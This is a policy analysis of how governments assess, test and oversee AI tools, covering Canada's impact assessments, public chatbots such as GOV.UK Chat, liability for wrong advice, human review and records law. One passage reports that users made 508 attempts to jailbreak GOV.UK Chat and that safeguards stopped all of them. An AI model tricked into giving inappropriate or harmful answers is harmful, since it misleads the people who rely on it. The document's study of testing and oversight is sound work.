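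A department could instead assess the assistant once for everything staff might do with it. The assessors would then have to guess at the harms, or assume the worst and apply Level IV safeguards even to tasks like fixing a typo. It would be more practical to ban staff from using the general assistant for decisions about particular people and organisations, and require a separate, assessed tool for those decisions, though the department would still have to check whether staff followed the rule.

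Public chatbots have nearly the opposite problem, because their use is obvious but they don't make decisions. The scope guide excludes a chatbot that directs people to government websites. GOV.UK Chat goes further by composing answers, but those aren't administrative decisions either. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a parent that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, so she never applies. She loses the money, but no official has made a decision that anyone could assess. GDS did complete a DPIA for GOV.UK Chat, but a DPIA is mainly about how the operator handles users' data, rather than whether the chatbot's answers are correct.

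When a vendor updates a system, the department may not be able to tell how significant the change is. Departments must update an AIA when a system's functions or scope change. According to the scope guide, an upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities is a significant modification, but retraining that doesn't significantly affect them is not. A department that runs its own model can tell which has happened. If a vendor replaces the model behind a claims tool overnight, the new version may write better French but omit more test results. The department will learn this only if it runs its own tests before and after the change.

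The 2023 directive also requires vendors to deliver every released version of their proprietary software to the department for safekeeping. This suits programs that the department installs, but the developer of a closed language model normally keeps the model on its own or a partner's servers and is very unlikely to hand over a copy. The directive gives the government a right to test such systems for an audit or a court case, but a later test is of limited use if the version that produced the disputed summary no longer exists.

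Some of the questions also predate current tools, despite a recent revision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) asks whether a model is "generative" and gives naïve Bayes as an example. Naïve Bayes is an old statistical method for sorting items into categories, often used in spam filters. It is generative in the technical sense that it models how the data in each category arise, but it doesn't write text. An official assessing a chatbot would tick the same box for a different reason. None of the risk questions covers how often the system makes false statements.

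On the pay assistant's form, the department answered that it had collected the training data itself, which added only one risk point. It never named the model that writes the summaries. If that model came from a commercial developer, the department collected at most a tiny part of the training data.

### How well departments carry out assessments

Published algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs) can't show how often an assessment stopped a project. The duty to publish applies before production, so a department that abandons a harmful system at the design stage never has to publish an assessment. The published record may therefore understate how effective AIAs are. It is also hard to tell whether an AIA was published late, because the project details don't include a launch date.

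In its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Secretariat reported perceived inconsistency in how departments reviewed their AIAs and consulted people about them. The accompanying *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the challenges. By the fourth review, in 2024, one of the Secretariat's goals was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that it still couldn't assume departments were complying five years after the directive took effect.

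Evidence from other countries is mostly discouraging. Few Dutch register entries include a fundamental rights assessment, and US agencies often left the inventory's question about impacts blank. Britain's data protection regulator found that many employers' DPIAs for automated recruitment lacked the detail the law requires, according to Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

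The British finding concerns employers in general, so it is limited evidence about government departments. It is still relevant to the FRIA because many DPIAs are inadequate despite having been a legal duty for years, so making an assessment compulsory evidently doesn't ensure that it is thorough. Adams and colleagues found a similar pattern across AI policy generally, with evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a framework was active.

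A completed assessment may also record a problem that no one then fixes, as when the Dutch city dismissed Avola's errors as too marginal to matter. A reviewer could have exposed the gap by asking how anyone knew the errors were marginal.

### Departments grade themselves

The most common criticism of the AIA is that the department that wants the system also scores it. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, noted this reliance on self-assessment in Canada's process and in similar tools from Dubai and Ghana. The department's own data modernisation team completed the form for the pay assistant.

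Self-assessment has advantages because the project team knows the system best and can still change the design easily. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in a register made Dutch officials question their systems, and a longer questionnaire probably has the same effect. But the team's answers also determine how much outside scrutiny it gets. At Level I there is no peer review, so a team that underestimates its risks can avoid the reviewer who might have corrected it.

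The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports 30 risk points for a tool that helps prioritise benefit claims. This low score put the tool at Level I, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify the people whose claims it affected. The score may be correct, but the rules did not require an outside expert to check it.

Peer review at higher levels is only partly independent. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses its own reviewers, who can be academics, officials from another government body or a contractor. A contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to review the system leniently.

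The fourth review proposed that a senior official approve each AIA and, before the system goes into production, send the Secretariat a summary of how it is "fair, effective, transparent". It also proposed that peer reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems.

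Senior approval is the weakest of these, because the official who approves the form is responsible for the programme that wants the tool. The summary would reach people outside the department, but the department may be tempted to word it reassuringly. Giving reviewers the AIA is much more useful. A reviewer who compared two answers on the pay assistant's form would see that the department had described the system as both closed and connected to other systems, which can't both be true.

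The campaign group AIGS Canada goes further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), calling for continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. In a safety case, the operator must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This reverses the burden of proof, because a department that didn't know how its system behaved would fail, whereas under the AIA it would choose the lowest score. AIGS Canada compares its proposals to safeguards in aviation and nuclear power. Such safeguards would be excessive for a tool that finds pay rules, but the comparison is more reasonable for a system that could refuse people housing or entry to the country.

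The Secretariat could also check a sample of AIAs each year, ask for the evidence behind the answers and publish corrected scores. It already tells departments to have documentary evidence ready on request. Checks would be most valuable for projects that scored just below a level boundary or barely qualified for the deduction, because one wrong answer in these cases can remove a safeguard.

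## Testing public chatbots and answering for wrong advice

A public chatbot usually makes no decision about anyone, so safeguards that depend on a decision, such as Canada's AIA, mostly don't apply to it. Its users depend instead on the testing its operator chooses to do and, if that testing fails, on whatever remedy the law allows.

### How a wrong answer gets through

Suppose a mother in England goes back to work and asks GOV.UK Chat whether she can now get free childcare hours for working parents. A family doesn't qualify if either parent expects to earn more than £100,000 a year, and her partner does. The correct answer is no, but an error could occur at any of five steps.

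| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing pages | Reduces GOV.UK's 700,000 or so pages to about 100,000 and splits them into sections | The childcare page is out of date, or the filter has removed it |
| Screening the question | Sorts the message by type | The model takes her question for a request for advice and doesn't answer it |
| Retrieval | Finds sections close in meaning to the question | The search finds a different childcare scheme, or misses the section with the income limit |
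| Writing | Composes an answer from those sections | The model invents a rule, or leaves out the income limit |
| Checking the output | Uses a language model to check the answer's tone, quality and any advice in it | The check passes a fluent answer that lacks the limit |

The page counts come from the transparency record that GDS published in October 2025.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts, which get most of the attention. If the answer correctly gives the children's ages and the minimum earnings but leaves out the upper limit, every sentence in it is true and matches the page it cites. The mother would have to read the whole page to find the missing condition, and the chatbot was supposed to save her that work.

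Errors from an out-of-date page are even harder for a checker to catch, because the wrong answer agrees with its source. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) describes an error that a British department found in Google's AI summaries. The summary gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online, when the official fees for incorporating a company were £124 and £100. The postal fee was £40 until 2024, so the summary may well have relied on an old page. GDS updates its search index whenever a department publishes a change, but this prevents the mistake only if the department has corrected the page.

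Earlier messages can also distort an answer, since the chatbot uses them to interpret new questions. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's page for users, advises people to clear their chats when they change the subject, because this makes answers more accurate.

### Three pilots before the launch

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023 on OpenAI's technology. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), colleagues from across government first tried to break it, then a dozen users tested it, and finally GDS invited 1,000 people to try it. A reply under GDS's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024) explains that content designers wrote ideal answers to sample questions and experts graded the chatbot's answers against them.

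Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful, but the experts were less impressed. GDS concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK, and saw a few cases of invented information, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some of the problems arose because the prototype handled whole pages, and some pages were too long for the model.

Two more pilots followed. GDS announced the first in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) and gave the numbers for both in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

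| Pilot | Users | Questions | Answers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, from November 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 | 1,084 |
| App, October 2025 | 641 | 2,670 in four weeks | 1,338 |

Between pilots, GDS changed the parts that had failed. It divided pages into sections, so the model received the relevant passage with its headings. On the website, some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot couldn't confidently answer, so GDS had it ask a clarifying question first. GDS also instructed the model to cite its sources, which reduced invented links.

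The Government Digital Service (GDS) judged each change on six criteria, including whether the answer stuck to the retrieved text, whether its facts were right and whether it was complete. An answer to the mother that left out the income limit would pass the first two and fail the third. A second language model did much of the routine scoring by comparing the chatbot's answers with reference answers. This scoring can be repeated after every change, but a model that grades another model may miss the same errors, so GDS also had experts read samples.

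When testers find a wrong answer, GDS looks for changes that improve answers generally and avoids fixes aimed at that question, because it has hundreds of thousands of pages to cover. The wrong answer may therefore remain until a general improvement happens to correct it, unless the fault is in the page itself.

Users also tried to jailbreak the chatbot, or trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers. GDS counted 508 attempts across the website and app pilots and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is a good result, but the count wouldn't include a successful attempt that nobody noticed. GDS had conceded before the website pilot that jailbreaking remained possible, but it also pointed out that ordinary users were very unlikely to see the resulting answers. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot generally knows that the result is unreliable, whereas the mother has no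 such warning about her childcare answer.

### What 90% accuracy means

The transparency record gives no accuracy figure, but in March 2026 GDS reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Its experts and automated tools applied a strict test, rating an answer accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question, and some of the 10% will have done little harm.

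The figure leaves out several things that a user would want to know:

- **Unanswered questions.** The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).
- **Topics.** An average of 90% could hide a much lower score on, say, visas.
- **Severity.** A wrong opening time and a wrong deadline for an appeal count equally.
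- **What people did next.** Nobody followed users to see who checked the source, or who gave up a valid claim.

GDS also reports that the chatbot outscored widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. That is plausible, since it was built to answer them, but GDS keeps its test questions private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The report that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful appears to rest on 45 survey responses, which would mean about 33 people said so.

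Canada reported higher accuracy than GDS but defined it less strictly, so the two headline figures don't show which chatbot is better. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested a similar service, AI Answers, in three trials and reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and then 96.7%. In the second trial, only 80.5% of answers were fully correct and useful. Roughly one answer in seven was therefore counted as accurate without meeting that standard, and some of those might well have failed under GDS's definition.

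The Canadian team published some details that GDS did not. Its chatbot's answers to follow-up questions were slightly more likely to contain errors. Reviewers from the employment department also found outdated instructions on their own web pages, so testing the chatbot improved the guidance for people who don't use it.

A small error rate produces many errors if enough people use the chatbot. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports that some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, and that the chatbot could answer up to half of routine enquiries. The table uses an upper estimate of 50,000 questions a day, all answered by the chatbot.

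| Questions answered | Wrong at 90% accuracy | Wrong at 96.7% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (about what the app received before its official launch) | 1,500 | 495 |
| 50,000 (one day) | 5,000 | 1,650 |
| 18.25 million (one year) | 1,825,000 | about 602,000 |

A person's risk of getting an inaccurate answer grows with each question. App users asked roughly two questions each in the first weeks. If 90% of answers are accurate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one inaccurate answer is 19% over two questions (1 − 0.9²) and 41% over five.

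Officials make mistakes too. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US tax authority (the IRS), sent staff to ask simple questions at IRS walk-in centres (*Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate*, 2026). They asked one of three tax questions on each visit (CPA Practice Advisor, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*). According to Greenback Tax Services' *IRS Walk-In Centers Gave Wrong Tax Answers in Nearly Half of Visits*, IRS staff answered wrongly in 46% of the visits in which they gave help.

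Three questions are too few to show that a chatbot beats a tax official. But the audit shows that 90% shouldn't be compared with perfection, and many people who avoid a government chatbot will read Google's summary instead of the official page. The main difference is that officials at different counters make different mistakes, while a chatbot that misreads the childcare rules may mislead every family in the same position until somebody notices.

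### Tests by journalists and auditors

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked it questions a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, apart from narrow exceptions. The chatbot then told a housing lawyer who tried it that a landlord may lock out a tenant.

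The reporters found these errors with ordinary questions about well-known local laws, so a modest test by city lawyers before the launch would probably have found them too. Mayor Eric Adams had to defend the chatbot, an episode that CX Today's *The UK Government is Experimenting with GenAI Chatbots* presents as a cautionary tale. Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, and the city strengthened its warnings. In January 2026, after the city had left it online with known legal errors for almost two years, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and announced that he would end it.

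Disclaimers don't protect people who are harmed when someone else follows a chatbot's advice. A business owner who followed the advice on tips would have taken money from workers, who had never used the chatbot or seen its warnings.

America.gov got its first outside tests within hours of its launch, when Associated Press reporters asked it about contentious subjects. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that its answers on climate change and presidential term limits contradicted the president but matched official sources. The site began refusing political questions while the president was still speaking at the launch. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers and others got refusals.

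The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that a day after the launch the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected the president's claim about record inflation. It also cites an early analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found the first day's answers generally grounded in evidence. The operator changed the chatbot's behaviour so quickly that the analysis was partly out of date by the next day. Testing a system like this once before launch is clearly not enough, and someone has to ask the same questions again after each change.

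In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a physician, asked the chatbot 37 questions on subjects such as autism and vaccines, and reported both right and wrong answers. Gounder also noted that its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines. In November 2025 one of these agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, rewrote its page on autism to cast doubt on the well-supported finding that vaccines don't cause it. A chatbot that repeated that page faithfully would mislead parents but still score full marks on a test of whether answers match official sources.

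These tests were useful but small, and the testers deliberately chose many sensitive questions. The results don't give an error rate for everyday questions about passports or pensions.

Auditors can demand an operator's own data, but the data may be poor. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) reviewed the IRS's live chats with staff and its automated chatbots, which date from 2021 and may not be generative. FedScoop reports that the IRS had no reliable measures of how people used them. One report showed a single employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allows only three. TIGTA (2026) also found broken links and inadequate responses in the chatbot for people who owe tax, and that chatbot's Spanish version didn't let users type a question.

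### Who pays for a wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

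In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone entitled to rely on it. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's statements. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt, the customer, should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more reliable than another.

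The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably not generative. But the argument about the link matters for governments, since GDS also relies on users to check the source. GDS would have a somewhat better defence than Air Canada, because it reminds users to do so with every answer.

Charles Richmond did worse in his case against the United States. He was a retired Navy welder who drew a disability pension and wanted to earn extra money driving a school bus. He asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing the pension. They told him the old rule, which Congress had since tightened, and gave him an out-of-date form. He relied on this advice, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

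In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) the Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as Congress has authorised. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone with his earnings, and an official's mistake couldn't change that. The Court didn't decide whether wrong advice could ever bind the government when no public money is at stake, but it has never upheld such a claim. Richmond also couldn't have won for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, excludes misrepresentation.

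An American who used a government chatbot that drew on an outdated page would be in nearly the same position as Richmond. She would have a better record of the advice than most people who ask at a counter, but under *Richmond* that record wouldn't get her the money.

British courts are more willing to hold public bodies to what they have said. Under the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*, a court can stop a public body from breaking a promise if breaking it would be an abuse of power. In the leading case, *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman a home for life in a particular care facility, then decided to close the facility. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise.

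A chatbot's answer will rarely meet the test. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, the court required a statement "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" from the tax authority and full disclosure from the taxpayer. GOV.UK Chat's warning that answers may be wrong is a qualification, and most people type a sentence or two instead of a full account of their circumstances. Courts also generally won't make a public body do something it has no legal power to do. If the childcare rules exclude the mother's family, a wrong answer can't normally create the entitlement.

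She could complain to the ombudsman, who investigates bad administration and can recommend compensation. But the government can refuse to pay, as it did in December 2024 after the ombudsman recommended compensation for women who learned too late that their pension age was rising.

### Whether governments should stand by their chatbots

The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied this problem before language models were common, in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). They examined the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a series of set questions and then gives an answer. They found that it presents complicated law as if it were simple, a practice they call "simplexity". Leaflets do this too, but the tool is more persuasive because its answers are quick, personal and free of qualifications. Generative chatbots are quicker and more personal still, although many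 carry a general warning.

*The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (2022) adds that the harm falls unevenly. Well-off taxpayers have advisers who know that informal guidance isn't law and who rely on formal rulings, which offer more protection against penalties. Everyone else uses the free tool and bears the risk if it is wrong.

There are good reasons not to bind the state to a chatbot's wrong advice. In *Richmond*, the Court feared that officials could, by giving wrong advice, in effect spend money that the legislature had never granted. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions could do this on a very large scale. Binding the state could also treat people unequally. If two families both earn too much for free childcare, it seems unfair for one to get it because the chatbot made a mistake only in that family's conversation. Agencies might also respond to liability by giving less advice, which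 would hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

Governments invite people to rely on their chatbots. Some testers of GOV.UK Chat believed that its answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, according to GDS's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS responded by explaining the risk more clearly. But Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* argues that a clear, personalised answer leads people to assume that the important interpretation has already been done, even if links to the guidance are available. The government can also test the system and fix the pages, which users can't do. If it saves money on phone calls while users bear the consequences of errors, it has too little reason to improve the answers.

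The arguments against binding the state are much weaker when the chatbot's advice is too strict. Suppose it tells another parent, whose family does qualify, that she can't get help, so she applies a year late. Paying her for that year would give her only what the legislature meant her to have, and would treat her the same as other families who qualify.

US courts have refused to hold the government to wrong advice from its officials. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), an official had wrongly told a woman that she didn't qualify for a social security benefit, so she delayed her application. The Supreme Court denied her the payments she had missed. Congress later softened this rule by letting the Social Security Administration treat someone whom its misinformation stopped from applying as having applied on the day she received it. Congress has also required the IRS to cancel penalties caused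 by its wrong written advice, if the taxpayer asked in writing and gave accurate information.

Both laws refer to information from an "officer or employee" of the agency. A chatbot is neither, so a person who gets the same wrong answer from one may have no protection. Legislatures could extend such rules to automated advice. When a chatbot's answer is too generous, they could waive penalties and interest and give people time to repay, without paying benefits that the law doesn't allow.

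## Human review and records when officials use AI

An official who uses a staff assistant or a decision tool can catch a wrong answer before it harms anyone, whereas a public chatbot's answers reach people without an official checking them. Governments rely heavily on these checks. Australian civil servants who use GovAI are told to check every response, and the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA, 2025) requires human review of everything its approved AI assistant generates. Such rules protect people only if the reviewers can find mistakes.

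### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the grants official's department has a colleague review every refusal that AI helped to prepare, including the sports club's. The colleague needs four things:

- time to read the club's application as well as the AI's list of failed criteria
- the source material, which here means the application and the scheme's rules
- the authority to disagree
- a record of what she decided and why

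An official who reviews an AI's decisions may have less authority than she appears to have. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, into a checklist. One question on it is whether overseers can change outputs in ordinary cases or only in exceptional cases defined in advance. An official who can overrule the AI only in those exceptional cases will have to approve some refusals she thinks are wrong.

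A record of corrections also helps the department judge the tool. GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record* points out that a reviewer's correction usually leaves no trace in the file. If a reviewer fixes 30 bad lists in a month and saves only the final letters, her managers will see only good letters and may conclude that the tool no longer needs a reviewer.

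Even a reviewer who has all four may defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that deferring can be a rational response to incentives. If a reviewer loses more than she gains by questioning the system, she will learn to stop, and she will get worse at detecting errors. A target for cases per day increases what she loses by questioning it.

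### How many minutes each case gets

The hours of review a caseload needs equal the number of cases times the minutes per case, divided by 60. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. In these cases, the creditor can win because the debtor never responded. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, although a file averages 55 pages. Law students who followed detailed guidelines for the researchers took 14.1 minutes per case.

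The table assumes that a full-time reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year reviewing. The middle row applies the 25.9% time saving that the researchers later measured with an AI tool, though the saving here may differ somewhat.

| Minutes per case | Hours for 30,000 cases | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the court's attorneys) | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 10.4 (careful review with AI help) | about 5,200 | 3.5 |
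| 14.1 (careful review without AI) | 7,050 | 4.7 |

Careful review with AI would still take more than two and a half times the hours the court spends now, so the AI saves time only compared with thorough review without AI, which the court does not currently do.

Worledge and colleagues also checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. No AI was involved in these reviews. The attorneys had the files and knew the law, so they most likely missed these problems because they were short of time.

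AI can also make the shortage worse. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) describes how staff who draft faster send more work to the same few experts, who become a bottleneck. The public can write faster too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) documents 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which AI reportedly increased the number or length of requests to government. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

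### Whether reviewers catch AI errors

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult questions each about food stamps. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong, so the suggestions were 53% accurate for some caseworkers and 100% accurate for others.

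The control group got 49% right, and caseworkers with the best chatbots got 76%. But on the questions that the researchers used to measure the effect of wrong suggestions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 18 percentage points from a baseline of 38%. On easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, it cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

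Caseworkers also rejected some of the chatbot's correct answers, so even those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

The caseworkers couldn't look up a rule when a suggestion seemed odd, because the researchers had asked them not to use Google or other tools. The experiment therefore tests review without source material, and a benefits official who can consult the manual might do better.

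The Los Angeles debt study gives some support for this. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 cases against seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, while others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages from the file. Accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and the students who had it worked faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students avoided.

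The quotations probably helped, because checking a quoted date against a page is much quicker than finding the date. But the study didn't test an assistant without quotations, so it can't show how much they helped. Dates and balances in a file are also easier to verify than a judgment about whether a club serves its community.

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have access to the evidence. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise marked 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others, and the teachers had a list showing which answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

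When the mark they were given was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that these teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark. The raw averages differ by about 14% (1.59 points from the fair mark against 1.39). When the mark they were given was too high, the AI label made no significant difference. If officials behave like these teachers, they will be worst at catching the errors that hurt people most, such as an AI recommendation to refuse a valid claim.

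Review can also use up the time that AI saves. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in Colorado that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits. Eight officials wrote 788 drafts on past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with AI found no overall gain in quality. On complex cases, editing took up the time the tool had saved. All eight officials still rated the tool as useful, so a department shouldn't rely on staff satisfaction to show that a tool works.

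### "Untenable" after staff cuts

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and report back to staff, but only with minimal privileges for the tools, a good risk management framework, and continuous monitoring of the tools and networks. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool remains responsible for the consequences.

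Rojas has a point about resources, since the Los Angeles figures show how quickly careful review outgrows a small staff. But he was speaking as a security official, and his safeguards mainly suit security. Minimal privileges can stop a tool from opening files it doesn't need, but they won't reveal that it has misread a claimant's income. Even after staff cuts, the department must follow the rule that high-impact AI needs suitable human oversight, and a shortage of reviewers is as much a reason to automate fewer decisions as to review fewer of them.

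Officials can oversee an AI system without checking every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles: a person *in the loop* approves each decision, one *on the loop* monitors and steps in when something looks wrong, and one *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Sampling is a common way to review overall performance, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected. In US unemployment insurance, federal and state teams audit a random selection of decisions every quarter, as Magesh and colleagues describe. If the Los Angeles court carefully reviewed a random 5% of its 30,000 cases, it could estimate the rate of serious defects to within roughly one percentage point in about 350 hours. But if 4% of all cases had such defects, the sample would contain only about 60 of them, and about 1,140 people would still have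 a judgment against them that the court should never have granted.

A second AI model can automatically check every case the first one handles, but it may share the first one's blind spots, and it can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI checkers on compliance tasks. Long records of how the work was done didn't make the checkers miss errors, but they led some checkers to confidently reject correct work. In a benefits office, that could delay a valid payment until a person has time to look at it, so the office would still need human reviewers.

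A department with few reviewers would do better to concentrate them on decisions that go against someone. It could give every proposed refusal a full review and check only a sample of approvals. More mistaken payments would get through, but a mistaken payment usually does less harm than leaving an eligible family without money for food. The Los Angeles court would need to do the reverse, because an approval there harms the debtor.

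### When a prompt becomes an official record

Archive laws require public bodies to preserve evidence of their business, which can include prompts. For US federal agencies, NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued on 21 August 2026, explains when it does. Whether AI material is a federal record depends on whether staff rely on it in a decision, use it for official business, share it or put it into an agency system. Using AI doesn't create a record by itself.

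| Material | Likely a federal record? |
|---|---|
| Research questions that an employee never shares or uses | No |
| An AI meeting summary that staff circulate | Yes |
| A log of staff prompts that sits unused in the AI system | No |
| The same log, once the agency captures it to investigate an employee | Yes |
| A prompt or answer that staff save in an agency system and use for official business | Yes |

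The old distinction between private jottings and official evidence makes sense. Archiving every request to shorten an email would be absurd, especially since FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million government users of discounted AI deals in May.

Records rules work less well for the person affected by a decision. A benefits official might ask ChatGPT whether a claimant's excuse for a late form is good enough, then copy two sentences of the answer into the refusal letter. The letter is a record, but the conversation may not be, because the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) doesn't necessarily treat material that stays only on a company's platform as something the official's agency has received.

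Even if an official's conversation with an AI is a record, the agency might be able to delete it almost at once. Staff may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. If the agency did so, a claimant who appealed a month later would get the letter but not the prompt, which might have shown that the official asked for reasons to refuse the claim.

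A careful agency would keep both the prompt and the output. The US National Archives and Records Administration tells agencies to document their decisions and protect the rights of the people affected, and an agency can decide that it needs the prompt for legal reasons. But each agency makes that judgement for itself, and staff in a hurry are unlikely to think about an appeal that nobody has made yet. It would be safer for decision tools to save both to the case file automatically.

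### Requests for a minister's chat history

British freedom of information law covers information that a public body holds or that someone else holds on its behalf. In January 2025 a requester asked for the entire ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His department, DSIT, refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle had mixed personal and official prompts, only the official ones counted as held by the department, and separating them in the format requested would have exceeded the £600 cost limit. But officials said they could answer a narrower request for a plain text copy of his official prompts and the responses.

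The department received that request the same day and answered it on 11 March. In DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), Kyle asks which podcasts would reach a wide audience, why small businesses are slow to adopt AI, and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" mean. He also asks for a simple explanation of antimatter, which is a reasonable way for a minister to prepare for a meeting. The prompts are harmless.

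The fact of the release mattered more than its contents. Earlier rulings had kept ministers' search histories private, according to The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*. A data expert in City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* was surprised by the disclosure and suggested it could set a precedent.

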